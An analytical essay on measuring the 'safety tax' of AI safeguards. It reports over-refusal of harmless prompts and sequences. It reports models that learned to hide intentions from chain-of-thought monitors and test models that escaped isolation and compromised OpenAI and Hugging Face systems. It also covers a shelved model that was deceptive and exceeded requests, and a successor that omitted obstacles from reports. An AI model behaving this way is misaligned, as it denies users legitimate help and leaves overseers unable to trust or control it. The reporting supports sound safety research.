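The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is negative when the two directions conflict. In a model with two parameters, let $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$. Their inner product is −1, so the corrected safety gradient is $(0, 2)$. Safety training still changes the second parameter but no longer pushes the first one the wrong way. This protection is exact only for tiny steps. Larger steps can still do some damage, and Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit on that damage.

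They compared average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge before and after the whole procedure.

| Parameters | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | +1.45 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | −0.68 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | +0.49 |

Two of the three models improved, so their tax is negative under the subtraction in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Sun and colleagues' formula can't go below zero, so it gives both models a tax of zero. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on safety tests rose from 44.03 to 92.80.

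A model can get worse at a particular skill even when its average score barely changes. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.76 to 33.73 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Small gains on three of the other tests offset less than half of that loss, but the average across the five tests fell by only 0.68. A customer who wanted the model for programming might care more about the LiveCodeBench score than the average.

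The baseline somewhat favors the method, because Sun and colleagues compare the finished model with the original, which never had the extra reasoning practice. They use a stricter comparison when deriving the method, between a training step on both safety and reasoning data and a step on reasoning data alone. A model with the same reasoning practice but no safety training might have scored higher than either column of the table. The results show that safety training and reasoning practice together need not make a model worse, but they don't isolate the effect of the safety training.

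Safety training worsened the model's performance most on harmless prompts. On three sets of harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% on average, and the safety-trained model refused 47.67%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.33%, still nearly five times the original rate. The model with the good reasoning scores seems to be the one that refused 47.67%, since the two have identical safety scores. Ordinary users send few prompts like these, so the refusal rate in normal use would be much lower. Still, judging by the reasoning tests alone, the loss would have appeared to be less than one point.

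### Filters around the model

A filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't make the model worse at mathematics. It does require extra computing, and it wrongly blocks some requests. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that read what a user sends and what Claude writes, and stop the exchange if they detect dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

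Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compared the same Claude model with and without these filters. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from real users, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by an estimated 23.7%, based on the length of a sample of users' requests and Claude's replies. The filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to under 5%.

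The refusal figure depends partly on where the developer sets each classifier's threshold, the score at which the system blocks an exchange. Sharma and colleagues picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. Their earlier prototype, built to be as hard to break as possible, refused too much to be practical. They also found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would get more of them than the average user.

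A year later, the extra computation had almost disappeared. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate input and output filters with one classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then added a classifier that uses less compute to screen exchanges first. It passed on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total. If the screening classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the main one uses 3, the pair uses 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units on average, compared with 3 for running the main classifier on every exchange.

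In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. The probe takes a weighted sum of numbers Claude has already calculated while writing, so it adds almost no computation. For a comparable open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

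Cunningham and colleagues list the final system's computing overhead as 3.5%, but that is a percentage of the computing the older classifiers used, not of the computing needed to run Claude. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to Claude's computing, the final system adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1%.

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, about a seventh of the earlier 0.38%. Most of that fall probably comes from different thresholds or different traffic, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% when they tested it. The drop in the computation required is much better evidence of a technical advance.

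### One model with two sets of safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released some of its models in pairs. It describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the system answers with an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos has some of these safeguards removed.

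Anthropic reported that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest it performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. A small average loss can still include a large loss for a few users. Suppose switching lowers the score by 20 points and happens in 5% of sessions. The average loss is then 1 point, but a user whose work always triggers the classifiers loses all 20. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 always switched to the weaker model on a test called ProgramBench, and several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model.

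Anthropic put the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same table of results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI on command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards on and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Logan Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the 5.1-point gap to the cybersecurity safeguards and points out that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

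This is a good paired comparison because the parameters are identical. But it measures only the difference between Fable's safeguards and the lighter ones in Mythos. The 5.1 points exclude any performance lost to the safety training that both versions share or to the safeguards that Mythos keeps.

The cost also changes as engineers adjust the classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that one August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A measurement from June would have overstated the cost to a biology student in September, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

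### Keeping written reasoning readable

Some safety techniques make a model perform worse than it otherwise would because they require the developer to give up an improvement. One is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI reads the model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to misbehave. This works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is going to do.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes experiments in which a monitor's verdict on a model's reasoning affected the model's reward during training. A small amount of this training produced models that were both more capable and better aligned. With too much, models learned to hide their intentions in the chain of thought while still cheating on tasks at a significant rate. Since it is hard to tell when this has happened, developers may have to avoid training the chain of thought so directly, a sacrifice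 the paper calls a monitorability tax.

A developer that puts no training pressure on its model's chain of thought gives up whatever that training would have added. To measure the loss, an experimenter could train one copy of a model with this pressure and one without, then compare their abilities. A chain-of-thought monitor would be no use for judging which copy behaves better, because the copy trained with pressure may have learned to fool it. The experimenter would have to look for cheating in the finished work instead.

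Besides leaving a model's reasoning alone, developers may be able to train it to be more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to keep more information about its eventual output in its chain of thought. The method helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, in models whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand. If it works on the largest models, some of the monitorability tax becomes an ordinary training cost, which is easier to measure than a gain the developer never made.

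### Why the figure may not hold for a more capable model

A safety tax measured on one model applies only to that model, and the next, more capable model may need a very different one. Cotton-Barratt (2024) explains why in *Safety tax functions*. He asks how much investment in safety, $S$, a dangerous technology needs to stay safe at each level of investment in capability, $C$. If both are measured in the same units, such as dollars or researcher-months, the required tax is the ratio $S/C$. A safety tax function shows how this ratio changes as capability grows.

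For a problem with a permanent solution, $S$ rises until someone finds the solution and then levels off, so the tax shrinks as $C$ keeps growing. Cotton-Barratt's example is fireproof building materials, which work even in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. For an ongoing problem such as computer security, $S$ never stops rising, because new systems give attackers new ways in. Most real problems combine the two, with one large problem to solve and then a smaller cost that lasts forever.

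He expects a typical tax to start low, climb to a peak and settle at a lower level. A weak technology needs little safety work. At the peak, developers have to pay for research into how to make the technology safe as well as for the safety measures themselves. Once that research is complete, only the measures remain. These invented numbers show the pattern:

| Total spent on capability | Total needed for safety | Required tax |
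|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

If a developer measured the tax in the first row and kept budgeting 1%, it would have 100 units for safety in the third row, where it needs 3,000. Cotton-Barratt guesses that whether developers keep doing enough safety work depends most on how high the tax peaks, and next on how suddenly the peak arrives. After a big jump in capability, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, measurements on weaker models would underestimate it.

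His tax also differs from what a paired experiment measures. He asks how much safety work is enough, while a paired experiment measures the cost of one technique, whether or not it is enough. That cost can stay at 1% from one model to the next while the technique gradually stops working. A developer can also accept a higher cost on a new model simply because the danger has grown. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said it had chosen a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cybersecurity skills, and that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests as a result. The classifiers were still more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

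The rate of wrongful refusals can also vary between models from one company without following any obvious trend. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models declined to assess biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused similar shares of the toxin sequences (83% and 76%), but Sonnet 5 also refused 38% of the harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused only 7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either kind. These models differ in many ways besides their safeguards, so the gaps don't measure the effect of the safeguards alone. They do show that one model's rate of wrongful refusals is an unreliable guide to another's.

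Experiments across model sizes don't yet show a clear trend either. The changes Sun and colleagues found at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters go up, down and up again. They also trained a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.63 to 85.29. But they used 15 times as many training examples for the largest model as for the smallest, and matched the difficulty of the examples to each model's ability. Because the method has to change with the model, even this series doesn't show how the cost of a fixed technique changes as models grow.

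The required tax also depends on how much risk a developer will accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and the lower the risk, the higher the tax at every level of capability. Where engineers understand a danger well, he expects the curves to lie close together, because extra safety mostly means adding backups. He thinks the curves for AI may be far apart, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. If they are, two developers with identical models could face very different taxes because one tolerates more risk.

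## Is the model without the technique what the developer would have shipped?

A paired experiment shows what a developer gives up by using a safety technique only if the developer would otherwise have released the baseline model, and often it wouldn't have. A company that drops one safety technique may replace it with another, delay the release, or keep selling its existing model.

### Five things a developer might ship instead

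The alternative closest to the paired baseline is the same model without the technique, released on the same day. The developer might instead ship the same model with a simpler safeguard, such as a basic filter. It might release the model later, after fixing the problem another way, or keep selling its previous model. It might also ship nothing, though this is mainly a possibility for a company with no earlier product.

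Suppose a developer expects to sell a new model for 12 months. The model delivers 100 units of usefulness a month without the technique, 90 with it, and 96 with a cheaper safeguard. The previous model delivers 70. If the developer waits three months, it can fix the new model with no lasting loss of usefulness and sell the previous one in the meantime. That gives 3 × 70 + 9 × 100 = 1,110 units over the year.

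The choices also differ in how many serious incidents the developer should expect. The previous model causes 4 a year, and the new model causes 8 a year with either the technique or the later fix. If the developer waits three months, it should expect 7 incidents over the year, 1 from the previous model in those three months and 6 from the new model in the remaining nine. All of these numbers are invented.

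| Choice | Usefulness over 12 months | Expected serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design (new model with the technique) | 1,080 | 8 |
| Same model without the technique | 1,200 | 60 |
| Same model with a cheaper safeguard | 1,152 | 20 |
| Same model three months later | 1,110 | 7 |
| Previous model all year | 840 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the same model without it, the technique looks like a good trade. The developer gives up 10% of the usefulness and prevents 52 incidents, losing about 2.3 units of usefulness for each one. If the developer would otherwise have used the safeguard that gives up less usefulness, the technique prevents only 12 more incidents and loses 6 units for each. Waiting three months would be slightly better than the safe design on both usefulness and incidents. If the developer would otherwise have kept its previous model, the safe design adds 240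 units of usefulness and four incidents.

Whether the technique loses more usefulness than waiting depends on how long the wait is. The developer loses 30 units for each month of delay, because it sells a 70-unit model in place of a 100-unit one. A four-month delay therefore loses 120 units, the same as the technique. A developer with no earlier product loses all 100 units a month while it waits, so it reaches the same loss after only 1.2 months.

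Choosing the wrong alternative changes only how much the developer seems to have sacrificed, not how the safe design compares with rivals. If the nearest rival's product delivers 85 units a month, the safe design is 5 units ahead. That margin is a lead of 15 minus a tax of 10 when measured from the new model without the technique, and a lead of −15 minus a tax of −20 when measured from the previous model.

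### Why a model that never refuses is rarely a product

Safety researchers often test a helpful-only model, which a developer trains to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. This is a useful control because refusals hide ability. A model that refuses every question about chemical weapons scores zero on a test of that knowledge, even if it knows the answers. Testers need a version that tries to answer to find out what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get from the model.

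Few companies would want to sell that version. It would help criminals as readily as anyone else, and most businesses don't want a customer-service assistant that will explain how to make a nerve agent. Customers with a good reason to need fewer refusals usually get a product with restricted access instead, as with Anthropic's Mythos models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws. A small group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Some of the published test scores are for the model with Daybreak Blue access, so they measure a real product, but not the one most customers use.

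Running a model with weak safeguards can be dangerous even as an experiment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company reduced its models' safeguards to measure the full cyber risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Since OpenAI created this configuration for testing, it would make little sense to treat it as the product the company would otherwise have shipped.

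Comparing the finished model with a helpful-only control also measures more than most engineers need to know, because the difference includes the effect of all the refusal training. If a developer is deciding whether to add one more filter to a model that already refuses most harmful requests, the right control is that model without the extra filter.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best documented recent case of a developer choosing between these alternatives. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It expected to offer the new model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*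 that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

On 28 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and tended to do more than it was asked without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

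GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI intended to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while it worked on the failings. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and published its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, on 17 November. If the model came out the same day, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for an upgrade, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended to release one.

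Without its alignment tests, OpenAI would probably have shipped GPT-6.1 Astra on time. The evidence for this is unusually good, because OpenAI had a release month in mind before it saw the problem. With the tests, it kept the previous model for longer and later released a model close to Astra. It is uncertain how close, because OpenAI may have changed a great deal besides the behaviour that failed the tests.

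The case also shows how a paired experiment can show a loss when the developer would gain from the technique. If an engineer had found a technique that fixed GPT-6.1 Astra in September but made it 5% less useful, the experiment would have shown a 5% loss. But OpenAI wasn't willing to sell the unfixed model, so its alternative in October was GPT-6 Astra. As long as the fixed model was better than GPT-6 Astra, the technique would have given OpenAI a better product several weeks sooner.

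It is much harder to tell how strict OpenAI's bar was. Jackson describes the failings of the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but gives no scores. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. So OpenAI didn't require the new model to match GPT-6 Astra on every measure. Without comparable results for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether it missed the bar narrowly or by a wide margin.

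One decision also can't show what OpenAI would do if it had more to lose by waiting. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, so OpenAI could keep selling it with fairly little harm to its business. Waiting still had drawbacks. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and that the news came just before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers. A company whose best product was a year old would have had more to lose.

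Other evidence suggests that OpenAI sometimes chooses to wait. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on GPT-6 Astra until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI later said it had paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. In a separate case, it paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks and rebuilt the safeguards around it. For OpenAI at least, shipping the same model later seems to be a realistic alternative.

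### When the law removes an option

Jackson argues that governments should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Under such a system, a developer could not lawfully ship a blocked model, however well it scored, so that model would not be an alternative to the safe design.

If the government in the invented example would block the new model both without the technique and with only the cheaper safeguard, the developer's most useful remaining option is to wait three months. The tax then falls from 120 units to 30, even though the technique has the same effect on the model.

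Developers rarely know in advance what a government will accept. Suppose there is some chance $p$ that officials would block the model without the technique, leaving the developer with its previous model for the year. The expected usefulness of trying to ship without the technique is then

$$1{,}200\,(1-p) + 840\,p = 1{,}200 - 360\,p$$

This is less than the safe design's 1,080 units whenever $p$ is above one third. A developer that thought the chance of a block was 40% would therefore use the technique even if it cared only about usefulness.

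Laws about how developers manage risk leave them more choice. CIO Dive reports that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, and that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should reduce the risk of harm and keep technical documentation for officials to review. As CIO Dive describes them, neither requires a particular technique, so a developer could replace an expensive safeguard with a cheaper one and still comply.

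Companies also set rules for themselves. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. In its *Preparedness Framework*, it promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. This is a weaker limit than a law, because OpenAI wrote the framework and can revise it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees their decisions.

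Whether to treat a company's own rule as fixed depends on the question. An engineer choosing between two techniques can reasonably assume that the rule will stay in force and exclude any model that would break it. Someone who wants to know how much the company loses by having the rule has to include those models. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the loss from the alignment bar is whatever OpenAI gave up by not releasing that model in October, and a technique that helped the model meet the bar would have recovered some of it.

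### How a developer can flatter its technique

Outsiders can see what a company releases, but usually not what it would have released instead, because release plans are commercially sensitive and unreleased models stay inside the company. The stated scope of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site, for example, is how deployed models perform in evaluations, which excludes models the company decides not to deploy. Even inside the company, a product manager and a safety researcher might disagree about what leadership would have approved.

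The developer therefore has a lot of freedom to choose a baseline. The safe design looks more useful when compared with a weak previous model, and safer when compared with a model with no safeguards. The developer in the invented example could announce that its safe design is 29% more useful than its previous model and prevents 52 of 60 incidents. Both figures are correct, but the previous model would have caused only 4 incidents, and the model that would have caused 60 was more useful than the safe design. Using both figures together compares the safe design with a model as weak as the old one and as dangerous as the unprotected new one, which the developer never had the option of shipping.

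A paper could also compare its technique with a cheaper, untuned safeguard. A badly tuned filter blocks too many harmless requests and misses too many harmful ones, so almost any other method looks good by comparison.

The safety comparison in *Path to Astra* is hard to interpret, even though OpenAI is open about it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, a model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says these runs lacked the usual cyber safeguards and don't represent normal use.

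A customer moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would want this comparison. But the two models also differ in ability and in much of their training, so the 32.5-point rise in refusals doesn't isolate the effect of the new safety methods. It also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without those methods. OpenAI could have shipped a less robust Astra or kept offering GPT-5.6 Sol for a few more months.

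### Testing before and after safeguards

Publishing results for a model both with and without its safeguards would make it harder to pick a convenient baseline. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, argue for this in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), though mainly as a way to assess danger. They want companies to report both pre-mitigation evaluations, which measure a model's dangerous abilities before any safety measures, and post-mitigation evaluations, which test whether those measures work.

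Testing a model only before or only after mitigation can mislead. A model may look safe after mitigation only because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, and the same safeguards could then fail on a more capable successor. Good safety results after mitigation also don't show how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model.

Bowen and colleagues found that most companies published safety test results from either before or after mitigations, but not both. OpenAI gave both for its o1 model. Anthropic tested the dangerous abilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term or reporting results for the finished models. Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and Alibaba gave only basic ones for Qwen-2.5. Meta offered a vague assurance about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation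 for R1.

They then ran their own tests on four models. They estimated dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They also rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on WMDP-Chem | Compliance with dangerous requests |
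|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The knowledge test alone can't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, and the compliance test alone can't distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. To show how a company might use both tests, Bowen and colleagues set limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they stress are arbitrary. Only GPT-4o exceeds both limits, which suggests that it needed stronger safeguards.

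Their test is an imperfect substitute for what they recommend. They had no access to any model as it was before its developer added safety measures, so both columns describe finished products. If safety training had removed some of a model's chemistry knowledge, the WMDP-Chem score would understate the knowledge the model had before that training. The study supports testing knowledge and compliance together, but it doesn't measure what any company's mitigations achieved.

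Publishing both kinds of evaluation would help outsiders check a technique's benefit more than its cost. Most customers don't pay for dangerous chemistry knowledge, so to show the cost, companies would also have to publish ordinary tests of coding or research for the two versions. Even then, neither version is necessarily what the company would otherwise have shipped. GPT-4o is a useful comparison because OpenAI did sell it. Its safeguards stopped half of the dangerous requests in this test, so without o1's safeguards, OpenAI might plausibly have used something like GPT-4o's rather than none at all.

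### Records that would establish the alternative

The most useful record would be a dated release plan written before the developer knew the safety test results. It would name the model, the intended release date, the safeguards and the customers who would get access. The public learned of the October plan for GPT-6.1 Astra largely because a newspaper reported that OpenAI had abandoned it.

A plan shows what the company intended if all went well, so an outsider would also need to know the company's fallback. Before testing a technique, the developer could write down what it would ship if the technique failed or cost too much, with rough probabilities if it was unsure. In the invented example, a developer that thought it was equally likely to wait three months or keep its previous model all year would expect (1,110 + 840) / 2 = 975 units without the technique. The safe design would then gain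 105 units, compared with the loss of 120 measured in the paired experiment.

Some of the remaining evidence probably exists already. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the leadership's responses should show which safeguards the company considered and which it rejected. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model like Astra before internal use, and the evaluation's results would show which models were never candidates for release. Test scores for each version under consideration, estimates of delay, and letters from regulators would provide most of the other evidence.

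On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents would mainly present evidence about risk, but a developer could easily add a page on what it would do if it stopped the run.

Much of this material is too sensitive to publish. Bowen and colleagues suggest that government AI security institutes should get access to pre-mitigation models under strict security. Officials at these institutes could also inspect release plans, but they would need to check when the plans were written. A plan written after the test results are in is much weaker evidence, because the developer then knows which alternative makes its technique look best.

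## When does the developer's own alternative decide whether a technique is used?

A developer with no rivals would still have reasons to avoid a safety technique that carries an alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives one for each kind of tax: customers value a weaker model less, high development costs discourage companies from investing in the technique, and each day of delay loses the sales the unaligned model would have made.

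Suppose that only one company sells AI. It has a million customers, who would each pay $100 a year for the unconstrained model or $90 for the safe design. None of them can go elsewhere, but the company still takes in $10 million a year less if it sells the safe design. Suppose the safe design also costs $5 million to develop and delays the launch by three months, during which the company has nothing else to sell. Its first-year revenue then falls from $100 million to $67.5 million, and with the development cost it ends the year $37.5 million worse off.

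Leike's point about delay applies only if some customers would pay for the unaligned model. Few would buy a helpful-only model, so a company loses little by waiting until it has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The argument is strongest for dangers that customers can't see or that mostly affect other people. A customer has a reason to pay for a model that is less likely to delete their files, but gains very little from a measure that slightly lowers the risk of a worldwide disaster, and might not notice if the company left it out.

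A more general argument also supports the internal comparison. The manager who approves a release can ship the safe design or the unconstrained alternative, but not a rival's model. If the rival's score doesn't depend on which one the manager ships, the choice changes the developer's margin over the rival by exactly the tax. A manager who values every extra point equally therefore doesn't need to know how close the rival is.

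### The safety-usefulness tradeoff

In Redwood Research's safety-usefulness tradeoff model, a developer can deploy a system in several ways, each with its own level of safety and usefulness. The developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and this limit is called its safety budget. A developer with a small budget will adopt only measures that barely affect the product, while one with a very large budget might choose not to train or deploy a model whose risks it can't reduce.

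Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Option | Usefulness | Risk of a major accident |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 100 | 20% |
| Light measures | 98 | 12% |
| Moderate measures | 95 | 8% |
| Clumsy measures | 92 | 9% |
| Heavy measures | 85 | 4% |
| No deployment | 0 | 0% |

The clumsy measures are a bad choice, because the moderate ones leave the system both more useful and less risky. The other five options make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options that a developer can't improve on in one respect without doing worse in the other. Each step toward safety along this frontier removes less risk per unit of usefulness lost. The light measures remove 4 percentage points of risk per unit, going from light to moderate removes about 1.3, and going from moderate to heavy removes only 0.4.

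A developer willing to give up 5 units of usefulness for safety picks the moderate measures and accepts an 8% risk. To lower the risk to 4%, researchers could find a version of the heavy measures that sacrifices 5 units instead of 15, which would push the frontier outwards, or someone could persuade the developer to give up 15 units. The first option leaves the system 10 units more useful than the second.

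Reducing the usefulness lost to a technique doesn't always change what a developer does. If researchers reduce the loss under the heavy measures from 15 units to 8, a developer who will give up at most 5 still won't use them. Another developer might have no fixed limit and treat each percentage point of risk as equal to one unit of usefulness, choosing the option with the highest usefulness minus risk. The options initially score 80 for no measures, 86 for light, 87 for moderate and 81 for heavy, so this developer also starts with the moderate measures. Once the heavy measures reduce usefulness by only 8 units, their score rises to 92 − 4 = 88 and the developer switches to them.

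An engineer who has nearly halved the tax on a technique can't tell from the experiment alone whether a company will start using it. Two companies that use the same safeguards today may respond differently to the same improvement.

Better evidence about a danger can help in the same way as a technique that requires giving up less. The essay's example is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Suppose the 20% risk in the table comes from a 50% chance that the system is a schemer, with a 40% risk of causing an accident, and a 50% chance that it is harmless. The heavy measures cut a schemer's risk to 8%, so the average risk falls to 4%. A developer that can't tell which kind of system it has must give up 15 units every time to reach 4%. With a reliable test, it would give up 15 units only for a schemer, or 7.5 on average, and still reach 4%.

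### A developer in a hurry and a developer that cares less

Redwood Research's essay describes two very different reasons for a limited safety budget. In the first, a "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs, but circumstances force it to keep going. It might think that a competitor one year behind would do something disastrous if it caught up. When this developer rejects a technique that exceeds its safety budget, the advocate should agree.

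Making a rushed reasonable developer more capable should lead it to devote more resources to safety. If each extra unit of capability is worth less than the one before, a more capable developer loses less by giving up a unit. The essay says this effect is weaker in practice, because advances spread to other companies through products, new employees, casual conversations and hacking.

The other case is limited political will, where the developer cares much less about the risk than the safety advocate does. Suppose some employees think one percentage point of risk is as bad as losing 3 units of usefulness, while the company's leaders think it is only as bad as losing 0.2. Given the numbers in the table, the employees prefer the heavy measures to the moderate ones by 73 to 71, and the leaders prefer no measures to the light ones by 96 to 95.6. Both groups accept every figure in the table, so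 measuring the tax more precisely wouldn't settle their disagreement.

If the leaders share the employees' values but underestimate the danger, evidence might change their minds. Otherwise the employees need some way to put pressure on the company, such as threatening to quit. The most efficient deal would be for the company to accept changes up to a fixed total cost and let the employees choose them. With a budget of 5 units, they would pick the moderate measures. A safety budget works well here because the employees want to reduce risk as much as possible.

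It works much less well when the pressure comes from people with other ideas about safety. Suppose a regulator favours a measure that costs 2 units and lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, because it is easy to explain and check. The light measures cost the same and lower the risk to 12%, but a company that mainly wants to satisfy the regulator will choose the regulator's measure. The tax can't explain this choice because it is the same for both. Redwood's essay treats such cases as plausibly more important than simple bargaining between a company and its safety-minded staff. It suggests ranking measures by political feasibility, which depends on their cost, who supports them, and how easily outsiders can verify them.

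A law that capped the risk itself would avoid this problem, since companies would look for the cheapest way to get below the cap. The essay argues that such a law is unlikely because companies will run a risk of AI takeover of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and governments that believed those figures would probably do something much more drastic than set a cap.

### Ten employees with very little influence

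Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes an extreme version of limited political will in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company that sometimes talks about the dangers of AI but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Ten employees do, and they can add safety measures as long as letting them continue is easier for the company than firing them. He sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. They can't make anyone else's job harder, because the company would then remove their measures. They can build something complicated only if the complicated parts stay inside their own team.

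The developer is choosing between adding a safety measure and leaving things as they are, and most of the people making that choice see little benefit in the measure. The choice also depends on how much staff time the measure takes, which tests of the model would miss. A company might keep a technique that uses 2% of its computing if that comes out of the safety team's share, but it probably wouldn't keep one that takes ten minutes of every engineer's day, even though that is also about 2% of an eight-hour day.

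Some readers thought even this scenario was too optimistic. Ten people at a company with about 1,000 researchers would be 1% of the research staff, but one commenter guessed they would get only 0.3% of the computing power, because the company would value their work less than other research. The commenter thought they could still do useful work with that amount. Their stronger objection was to the idea that the ten could avoid inconveniencing anyone, because in a large company even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting people. This seems right, and it suggests that the ten employees would need either a little more influence than Shlegeris gives them or measures that their colleagues want. Another commenter proposed measures that the company would have a commercial reason to keep because they improve the main product, for example by catching jailbreaks.

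In one version of the scenario, the careless company is also the clear leader in AI, which Shlegeris considers quite plausible. This is perhaps the best example of the developer's own alternative deciding whether a technique is used. If the company is 30 points ahead of its nearest rival and a technique has a 5-point tax, it could use the technique and stay 25 points ahead, but it refuses because it sees no reason to give up 5 points. A company may be willing to give up far less performance for safety than its lead would allow.

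Shlegeris suggests that more responsible companies behind such a leader should perhaps prioritize research that the leader could adopt, even over reducing the risks from their own systems. Their techniques would be useful only if they required few extra resources compared with what the leader would otherwise ship.

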